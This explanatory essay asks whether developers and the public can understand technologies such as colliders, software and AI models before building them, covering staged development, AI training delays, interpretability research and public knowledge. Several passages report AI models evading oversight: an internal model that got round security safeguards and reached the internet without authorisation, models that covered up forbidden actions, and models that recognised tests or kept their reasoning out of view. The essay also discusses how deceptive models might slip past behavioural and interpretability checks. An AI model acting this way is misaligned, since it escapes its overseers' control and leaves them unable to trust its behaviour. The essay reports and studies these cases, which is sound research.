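*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. A number that small is a very poor guide to the real risk, because once the calculated risk is far below the chance of a flaw in the calculation, making it smaller has almost no effect on the total.

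A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not very pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Before the RHIC, an American collider, began running, physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the risk they had calculated.

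The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions in space, without allowing for the fact that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected this after the RHIC had been running for five years, and their new estimate of the risk was lower than the original. So the case is good evidence that experts overlook flaws, but also a reminder that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion.

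The weakest part of the method is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. Someone who put that likelihood at 50%, while accepting the same chance of a flaw, would estimate the total probability of catastrophe at one in 2,000 instead of one in a million. The formula cannot show which estimate is right, but it does require people who cite a tiny risk to state how much they trust the argument behind it.

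Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, though an estimate of one in a billion has little room to fall. A more common objection is that if tiny chances of catastrophe matter, people may do nothing at all, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection to taking AI risk seriously, and replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection well, but these probabilities are mostly rough judgements by experts.

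The practical remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the full probability in the example falls to about two in a billion. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did something like this. They argued first that any black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes should carry an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. But separate arguments from the same community may share a mistake, just as separately written programs did when Knight and Leveson tested them.

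Understanding a technology on paper therefore has much the same limit as testing it. A good argument can make a disaster seem very unlikely, but no single argument can justify putting the probability of disaster far below the chance that the people who made the argument overlooked something.

### Building in stages

Makers can also combine the two methods by building a technology in small stages and studying each before building the next. Enrico Fermi's team did this in Chicago in December 1942 with the first nuclear reactor. Neutron-absorbing control rods kept the reaction from starting. The team pulled the last rod out a little at a time, and Fermi predicted where the neutron count would level off after each movement. If a count had risen past his prediction, they could have pushed the rod back in. Each step was harmless and tested the part of his theory that the next step would depend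 on, so he didn't have to trust the whole theory at once.

Creators who build a technology in stages need to know only enough to be sure they can contain the damage if the next stage fails, which is less than understanding the finished product. For example, drug companies first give small doses to a few volunteers, and people who have called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing can still allow research on embryos in a dish. Building in stages also answers part of Collingridge's dilemma, since people learn about the technology while they can still easily change it.

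Building in stages to learn about a technology's dangers fails when there is no safe small version. Nobody could set fire to a little of the atmosphere to see whether the fire would spread. A single mirror bacterium that could live outside the laboratory would already be dangerous, because it could multiply. Researchers could first make mirror proteins and then the machinery that builds them, neither of which could spread. But each step would make the final one easier, so scientists disagree about where to stop. In such cases the stages don't gradually reveal how dangerous the final product is, and people have to decide from theory whether to build it.

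Introducing a technology in stages also fails to reveal harm that appears only at scale. Around 1930 manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators. A trial in a thousand kitchens would have confirmed that CFCs were safer for the families who used them, and a trial in a million kitchens probably would have too. CFCs damage the ozone layer because they accumulate high in the atmosphere over decades, so no trial of a few years would have exposed the problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out on paper that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to limit CFCs.

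Action on CFCs came late, but it worked fairly well because chemists could find substitutes and the harm was slow. The ozone layer is recovering. Collingridge was right that late correction is expensive, but the CFC case shows that it can still be worth the money. It also shows that scientists can sometimes use theory to identify a harm at scale before they can measure it.

AI developers build in stages of a sort, since each model is a step towards a more capable one. Amodei thinks the current models give researchers plenty to study. But a more capable model may do things that earlier models could not, such as recognising that it is being tested, and results from the earlier models may no longer apply. If each model helps to build the next, developers may also reach a new stage before they have finished studying the last one.

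In November 2026 Amodei wanted the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could extend the period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Mathur notes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it exempts work on safety and security. A rule like this gives people time to try to understand the new model, but doesn't require that they understand it by the end of the period.

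### What waiting costs

Waiting does harm even when it is wise. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying a treatment can kill people just as releasing one recklessly can, although nobody can identify those who die because of the delay.

How long to wait depends on what the delay achieves. Suppose that a technology would save a million lives a year, but has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. If it is delayed for a year, a million people die whom it would have saved. If researchers use that year to cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%, the delay also saves 8 million lives on average, so it is worthwhile. If they learn nothing, the million people die for no benefit. Almost any useful delay is worthwhile when extinction is at stake. Hardly any is justified for a technology that can do little damage, such as a radio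 chip whose worst failure is a dropped call.

The loss may also be smaller than it seems if people can keep using existing technology. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if developers stopped work on better models today. It discusses an AI Futures Project plan for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Existing models would not help a patient whose disease only a more capable model could cure.

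Competition makes it harder to wait for understanding. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the position of AI companies to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather spend a year studying their models than race each other. Each still does better by going ahead, because it gains a lead if the other waits and avoids falling behind if the other doesn't. They therefore end up in the race that neither wanted. A good argument for understanding first won't change this, but a law might, as might an agreement if each company can check that the other is keeping it.

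Real companies sometimes delay work on their own. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei gives one reason restraint may hurt a company less than the simple game implies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes this effect but points out that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

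### What a six-week delay achieved

Anthropic's delay from November to January is a useful test of how much time one company can gain. Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic had raised its standards for starting the next training run, and wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It was also checking major changes to its algorithms before using them in training, to assess their safety and how easily people could monitor the result. Those checks are a modest form of understanding before building, but most of the rest is security work that Anthropic could do without learning anything about how a model thinks.

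Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But in simulations by the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might develop, the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic had put off one training run but not the research that makes later models better.

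The project expects waiting periods to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule while AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, applied to every improvement in the models, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. They also measure only how much later a danger arrives, and six weeks of work by a hundred more people could make the next model safer without delaying it.

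It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. TechTrenches notes that Amodei said an earlier decision to hold back a model called Mythos from February to June probably used up much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day he announced the training delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't consider it a disaster.

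Amodei worries about China, whose models he estimates are six to 12 months behind American ones. Lifland expects the work to take many years, and the United States would lose its lead well before the end of a wait that long. This is why Lifland wants an international agreement. In 2025 Amodei wrote that if the two countries reached powerful AI at the same time, competition would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

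Amodei prefers rules that stop a company from training or releasing a model until its safeguards improve, because such rules give the company a reason to make safer technology (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Lifland would instead limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The first kind of rule ends when somebody judges that the safeguards are good enough, so it depends on that judgement being sound. A limit on computing power slows research whether or not anyone can tell how safe a model is, but it also slows projects that would have been harmless.

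thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If he would, his real objection to a pause is that rivals would not join it, and the remedy is an agreement that everyone can verify. If he would still refuse, no agreement could satisfy him, and he would have to show that the benefits of going ahead are worth the risk of building something its makers do not yet understand.

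## Whether creators can understand highly complex systems

A pause gives creators time to study what they are building, but it won't help if the system is too complex for anyone to understand. Trained AI models may be that complex, and so may some ordinary software, even though people wrote every line of it.

### Software that outgrows its programmers

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argues in *Overcomplicated* (2016) that many computer systems have become too complicated for anyone to understand fully, including the experts who build and run them. He begins the book with 8 July 2015, when United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading for more than three hours, and the Wall Street Journal's website went down. The faults were unrelated, though many people had suspected a coordinated attack.

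Arbesman traces this to decisions that each make sense at the time. Programmers add to old software because replacing it is expensive and risky, and they connect it to other systems because that makes it more useful. They also have to handle exceptions. A calendar program might start from the rule that a year has 365 days, but it needs another rule for leap years, another for years such as 1900, which was not a leap year, and another for 2000, which was. It also needs rules for when each country changes its clocks. Each rule is easy to understand, but a large program has many thousands of them, and they can affect one another.

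A program that makes 60 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2⁶⁰ possible routes through it, more than a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion routes every second would need about 36 years to check them all. Dividing the program into modules lets programmers ignore most of the combinations of decisions, but only as long as the modules are separate.

Arbesman advises studying such systems as a naturalist studies animals, by watching them, tinkering with them and collecting their odd failures, and accepting that the resulting knowledge will be partial. This is realistic for existing software, but it may set too low a standard for the people who make new software. Unlike a naturalist, a company can redesign what it studies by removing features, rewriting old code or deciding not to connect two systems.

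### Proof without understanding

Engineers can sometimes be sure what a program will do without tracing every path through it. In formal verification, they write a specification, an exact statement in a logical language of what the program must do, and then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. A separate, much simpler program checks each step of the proof.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. People had already tested the code and used it in several projects, but the work on the proof uncovered another 144 faults. The labour required has mostly limited verification to small, critical programs, but Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making it feasible at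 a much larger scale.

A proof covers only the properties included in its specification. In 2005 researchers proved that the procedure devices use to join most protected Wi-Fi networks keeps the encryption key secret. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it had already used, and could then read some of its messages. The proof was still correct, because the attacker never learned the key, but nobody had thought to require that a device install each key only once.

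Mathematicians can be certain that a result is true without understanding why. In an extreme example from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. To be sure that the hypothesis was true, mathematicians needed to know only that the checking program was sound and that it had checked the right statement. They can work out why the hypothesis is true afterwards.

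The main obstacle to verifying a large neural network is writing the specification. Researchers can prove that small changes to a photograph will not alter how certain networks classify it, but nobody knows how to turn "does not deceive its users" into a formula about billions of weights. Researchers would first have to find out what the numbers inside the network represent.

### From neurons to circuits

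VandeHei and Allen point out that every leading AI company now has a team that tries to work out what its own models are doing. These teams can collect data much faster than people who study brains, but have difficulty making sense of it. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, whereas he can look at billions of signals from an artificial network within minutes.

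Researchers had some early success in understanding the neurons, or calculating units, of networks that classify pictures. For example, they found that a neuron that responded to cars relied on other neurons that detected wheels in the lower part of the car. In language models, however, most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents concepts with combinations of neurons and so can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 might mean "chair", and 2 and 3 might mean "bread". Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs and might conclude that its behavior made no sense. A thousand neurons with one concept each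 could represent a thousand concepts, but the same neurons form 499,500 pairs, and larger groups allow many more.

To untangle the combinations, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity of the first. If *x* is the list of numbers that a group of neurons produces at one moment, the autoencoder approximates it as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

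Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, called a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training penalises the autoencoder for copying *x* inaccurately and for using many features at once, so it learns to describe each *x* with only a few. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers, or another AI model, read the passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label.

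The label researchers give a feature is a guess until somebody tests it. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, compares this testing to biology. Researchers switch off the part of the model they think produces a behavior and see whether the behavior stops. They can also amplify a feature. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model kept mentioning the bridge in conversations about other things.

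The next step is to trace how features act on one another. A group of features that work together is called a circuit. Amodei describes what happens when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas:

1. The word "Dallas" activates a feature for Dallas.
2. A circuit that deals with location causes this feature to activate one for Texas.
3. The features for "Texas" and "capital" together activate one for Austin, and the model gives that answer.

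The model could instead have memorised the answer to the whole question. Anthropic's researchers tested this by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", so in this small case the researchers had design understanding.

### What the maps left out

In 2025 such cases covered very little of any model. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By that estimate, the company had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features. It had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected there to be millions. Its researchers wrote that year that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

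The features also captured the model imperfectly. In 2024 OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction made from 16 million features. The altered model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstruction was missing much of what made GPT-4 capable.

Some of the features may not have been real. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Attempts to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Other researchers applied sparse autoencoders to untrained networks with random weights, and the features they found often scored about as well on the usual measures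 as those from trained models.

Even a correct map of a system's concepts would not show how the system is using them. David Chalmers points out in The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* that a person who finds the concept "war" active inside a system still doesn't know whether the system represents a war as happening or is trying to start one. He wants researchers to develop "thought logging", a running record of what a system treats as true and which goals it is pursuing, though he admits that a complete log is practically impossible.

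### A change of aim

Amodei's 2025 essay set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Interpretability researchers have since become less ambitious about fully explaining models. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards solving particular safety problems.

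Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work by breaking them into parts. It now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does some basic science. One reason is the need to find out why models have misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that developers can learn less than before from the reasoning a model writes down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

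One of the newer tools turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the greater the reward. If the description omits something important, the reconstruction should be poor.

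Anthropic used this tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. Testers need to know this to decide which results to trust. But the training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true, so the team checked its findings by other methods. Durán and Jongsma's complaint about programs that explain other programs also applies here, since the tool consists of two more opaque models. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

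### Already clean?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that much of the field had given up on neurons too early, which he had helped persuade it to do. His best-known evidence for giving up on them was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, apparently because the network had packed two unrelated concepts together. When he looked at the same pictures again, he saw that they all contained a V shape. He now thinks that most neurons have one main job, and that researchers missed it because they had poor tools and expected neurons to correspond to nouns.

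Some neurons have several functions that look unrelated, but Cammarata thinks these usually develop from a single function during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron, in an example quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, responded to "pr", some Bengali text and strings of apparently random characters. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words beginning with "pr".

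In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. As thezvi points out, comparing 1.7% with 90% is unfair because the models and standards were different. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to the 2023 model and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the figure could change much more depending on how "one meaning" is defined. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages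 and to steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a follow-up from Goodfire by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, used stricter tests. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage of text, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The team also switched neurons off and used the descriptions to simulate their strongest responses. This repaired 73% of the damage that simulating those responses could repair.

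These tests are better evidence than a researcher's feeling that a neuron makes sense, because a wrong description would probably fail them. But random text is an easy comparison. A short description of a neuron that responds to Colorado will distinguish an article about Denver from a cake recipe, but may not reveal whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons mix meanings, and describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second function connected with "tornado". Someone describing ordinary behaviour can mostly ignore such rare functions, but they matter a great deal when looking for a hidden danger.

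Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda also worries that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, too many for anyone to inspect by eye.

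Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center gave the lowest estimate. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they concern different things. Someone who knows 90% of the words in a contract may still not know what they are agreeing to. Cammarata's work makes it more likely that researchers can learn a network's vocabulary, and he expects each explanation to make the next one easier. Whether they can also explain how whole networks reach decisions is still unknown.

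### Looking for a liar

The most important practical use of interpretability would be detecting whether a model is deceiving its makers. A deceptive model can give testers the answers they want, but it would have more trouble faking the internal activity that produces those answers. Nanda used to think this made interpretability a realistic route to very reliable safeguards, but in May 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained why he had changed his mind.

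He thinks the argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model may have missed it because their tools reconstruct the model imperfectly, or because the deception takes a form they did not think to look for. He expects neither method to be highly reliable against a system much more capable than people, where high reliability means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still wants developers to use interpretability, because it may catch some of what other methods miss.

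Suppose that behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in ten and that internal tests miss three in ten. If their errors are independent, only three in a hundred deceptive models will pass both. That is a large improvement but still 30 times the standard of one in a thousand. The errors may also be linked, since a model capable enough to fool one test may be more likely to fool the other.

The case for examining a model's internals has become stronger in one respect since Nanda wrote. He thought that reading a model's written reasoning was probably a more promising way to catch deception in the near term than examining its internals. If newer models can do more without writing anything down, as Lindsey reports, reading their reasoning will catch less, and developers will have to rely more on internal tests even if those tests are still unreliable. Nanda also acknowledged that large numbers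 of advanced AI systems doing research might make discoveries he could not foresee.

### Code that nobody wrote

AI may also reduce how well people understand ordinary software. A programmer who writes a function has to work out what it should do, but someone who asks an AI model for it can skip that work and may find out what they missed only when the function fails.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin measured this effect in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the work. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had not, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could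 have been due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Those who handed most of the work over to it tended to score below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these habits at random, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more skilled. The experiment is good evidence that people can produce working code without learning how it works, but because it lasted only about an hour, it can't show whether a company gradually stops understanding a product that its staff maintain for years.

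AI can help people understand software as well. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems that its models helped it find in its own systems, and Amodei considers that number typical of the industry. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* notes that many companies where AI has found such problems had already been through security audits and paid outsiders to report faults. The programmers who wrote the code had not understood it well enough to see what was wrong. An AI model could also explain an old program whose authors have left, which would have greatly helped the teams that Weizenbaum described.

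The danger is greatest when AI works on its own successors. According to a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026) that Amodei fears people might neither take part in such work nor fully understand it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are growing almost twice as fast as a year ago, and attributes much of the acceleration to the company's use of its own models. Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence for this estimate from the public, citing commercial sensitivity.

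In such a process, people could lose their understanding of the training procedure, the one part of a neural network that they had fully understood. They could ask the AI to explain its changes, but they would need a way to check the explanation. Tigges and colleagues did not have to trust the agents that described the neurons, because they could test whether the descriptions predicted anything. A company could test an AI's account of its own code in the same way, although this would take up some of the time that the AI was meant to save.

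### Which understanding is within reach

Creators have most of the operational understanding they need for familiar uses of their systems, and they can get more. That understanding is weakest in conditions nobody has tried and with models that behave differently when tested. Tools that examine a model's internals could help with both problems long before anyone can explain a whole model.

Design understanding is patchier. A programmer can have it for a small program, and a team can have it for a large one if its members know their own parts and somebody keeps track of how the parts fit together. AI developers have it for their training procedures, as long as people still write them, and for a few circuits, such as the one that connects Dallas to Austin. No individual will hold a whole large model in mind, since reading a list of a billion features at one per second would take nearly 32 years.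 That need not matter if engineers can look up the part they need. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic's Chris Olah has raised the more serious possibility that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In that case, engineers might answer many "what if" questions correctly without knowing which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

Creators may never be able to learn everything a versatile technology can do. What a language model can do depends partly on how people phrase their requests and which tools they connect to it, so its makers can't list every possibility in advance. Similarly, the makers of radar did not foresee the microwave oven. Developers can still test a model for a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and one successful attempt proves that the model has it. Repeated failures are weaker evidence that the model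 lacks the ability, because a differently worded request might still succeed.

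## Whether the public can understand enough to judge

Developers who can't list everything their model can do usually know they can't. Other people may not notice the gaps in their understanding of a technology, and someone who already feels well informed has little reason to ask questions about it.

### Zips and tin openers

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices, a tendency they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and tin openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an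 expert's account. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower scores than they had at first.

The illusion was weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as cooking pasta. People therefore seem to overrate their design understanding more than their operational understanding. This somewhat supports de Jong's view that public debate mostly doesn't require understanding a technology's inner workings.

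Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, had already raised a similar objection to the 2002 instructions. Participants who first rated how well they knew what a tin opener does, and only later realised they had to explain how it works, were less overconfident than they seemed. But everyone knows what a tin opener is for, so the experiments don't show that people can tell how much they know about the possible uses of a new technology.

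People can also feel that they understand something because somebody else does. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told volunteers about invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows, and said that scientists either understood the phenomenon or did not yet. In the last of their four experiments, with 257 volunteers, people rated their own understanding at 2.10 on average if they had heard that scientists understood, and 1.90 if not, according to Brown University (2016). The difference is small, but there should have been none, because nobody had explained the phenomena to either group. In another experiment, the difference disappeared when volunteers heard that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret.

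When a company assures customers that its engineers understand a product, some customers may feel that they understand it too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make other people's knowledge easier to reach.

Keil (2010) is more hopeful in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*. He agrees that lay people's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, but suggests that scientists' explanations may not be so different. He also suggests that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others know. If so, the public's ignorance of mechanisms matters less than whether people realise when they need to ask someone.

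### Knowledge and opinion

In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed the food, the worse they scored and the better they thought they understood it. The same pattern appeared in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. *Perceived subjective versus objective knowledge* adds that people who know less may also be more eager to share what they know. The most confident speakers at a public meeting may therefore not be the best informed.

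People who oppose a technology may misunderstand the science and still have informed reasons to object. A farmer who knows little about genetics could know a great deal about seed companies. Fernbach's team tested knowledge of genetics, but people also object to modified crops for other reasons. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites a finding that only 57% of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, but it also mentions worries about herbicides and the power of large agricultural companies.

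Most people who are confident in their knowledge are not extreme opponents either. In a survey on genetically modified cattle, *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle*, about 21% of the most confident were extremely negative, compared with 10–14% of the less confident. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023), a survey of British adults, found that strong supporters are confident too, but that only the people most favourable to genetics had the knowledge to justify their confidence.

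The broadest evidence on whether knowledge brings agreement comes from Nick Allum and colleagues, who in 2008 combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts were slightly more favourable to science. After allowing for differences such as age and education, the correlation was about 0.08, which means knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The relationship differed more between technologies than between cultures.

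Later studies have not found the link to be much stronger. *How does Information Exposure Affect Public Attitudes Toward GMO in China?* describes it as weak and unstable for genetically modified organisms, and cites a study in which more educated people were more sceptical. In the United States, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2017 that political or religious divisions over stem cells and climate change were wider among people with more education and scientific knowledge. They did not find this for genetically modified food.

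A government that required understanding to win people over would therefore probably be disappointed. But understanding can still change what people think, even if the average link is weak. Suppose that after learning about a technology, 12 people in every 100 turn in favour of it and ten turn against it. Average opinion hardly moves, although 22 people have changed their minds. Surveys like those Allum's team combined also compare people who already differ in many ways, so they can't show what would happen if the same people learned more. In an experiment by Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues, students who spent five weeks learning the science of genetic modification became more favourable to it.

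Making people aware of their ignorance seems to change less. Fernbach reported in 2013 that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times and reported in 2021 that people again rated their own understanding lower but did not become more moderate.

All this makes it hard to strictly require that society understand a technology before it is built. Officials can't rely on asking people whether they understand, since some of the most confident are wrong. Informing people before asking for their opinion is safer than testing them and ignoring those who fail, because whoever wrote a test on gene editing, for example, could use it to exclude opponents. Until the 1960s, several American states used literacy tests in much the same way to stop Black citizens from voting.

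### What the public hears about quantum technology

De Jong complains that explanations of quantum technology are physics-heavy, but one of her supporting figures looks too high. She says that 81% of Dutch news articles explain the physics, and cites a paper on a survey of Leiden residents. *Quantum in the media* (Meinsma, Rothe and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 385 Dutch newspaper articles that dealt with quantum science or technology. Of the 178 that mentioned quantum technology, 90 (51%) explained at least one of three basic ideas. *In a state of superposition* (Meinsma, 2026) reports a share of 54% for TEDx talks. De Jong's figure of 70% covers only talks by experts, so it may still be right.

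Her complaint is stronger about what the articles leave out. A third of them mentioned benefits, but only 5.5% mentioned risks and 3.4% discussed how the technology could solve problems or improve people's lives. Only two of the 385 articles mentioned quantum sensors, which Meinsma notes are likely to reach the market well before quantum computers. A regular reader could easily learn that a particle can be in two states at once without learning what products might come of it.

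Researchers who test public knowledge of quantum technology have also mostly tested physics. Leiden University's *Do you know how quantum can change society?* (2024) describes a quiz that asked residents to match internet memes with statements about quantum phenomena. One correct answer was that measuring a particle can change its behaviour. Someone could choose it without knowing that a quantum computer might break a bank's encryption.

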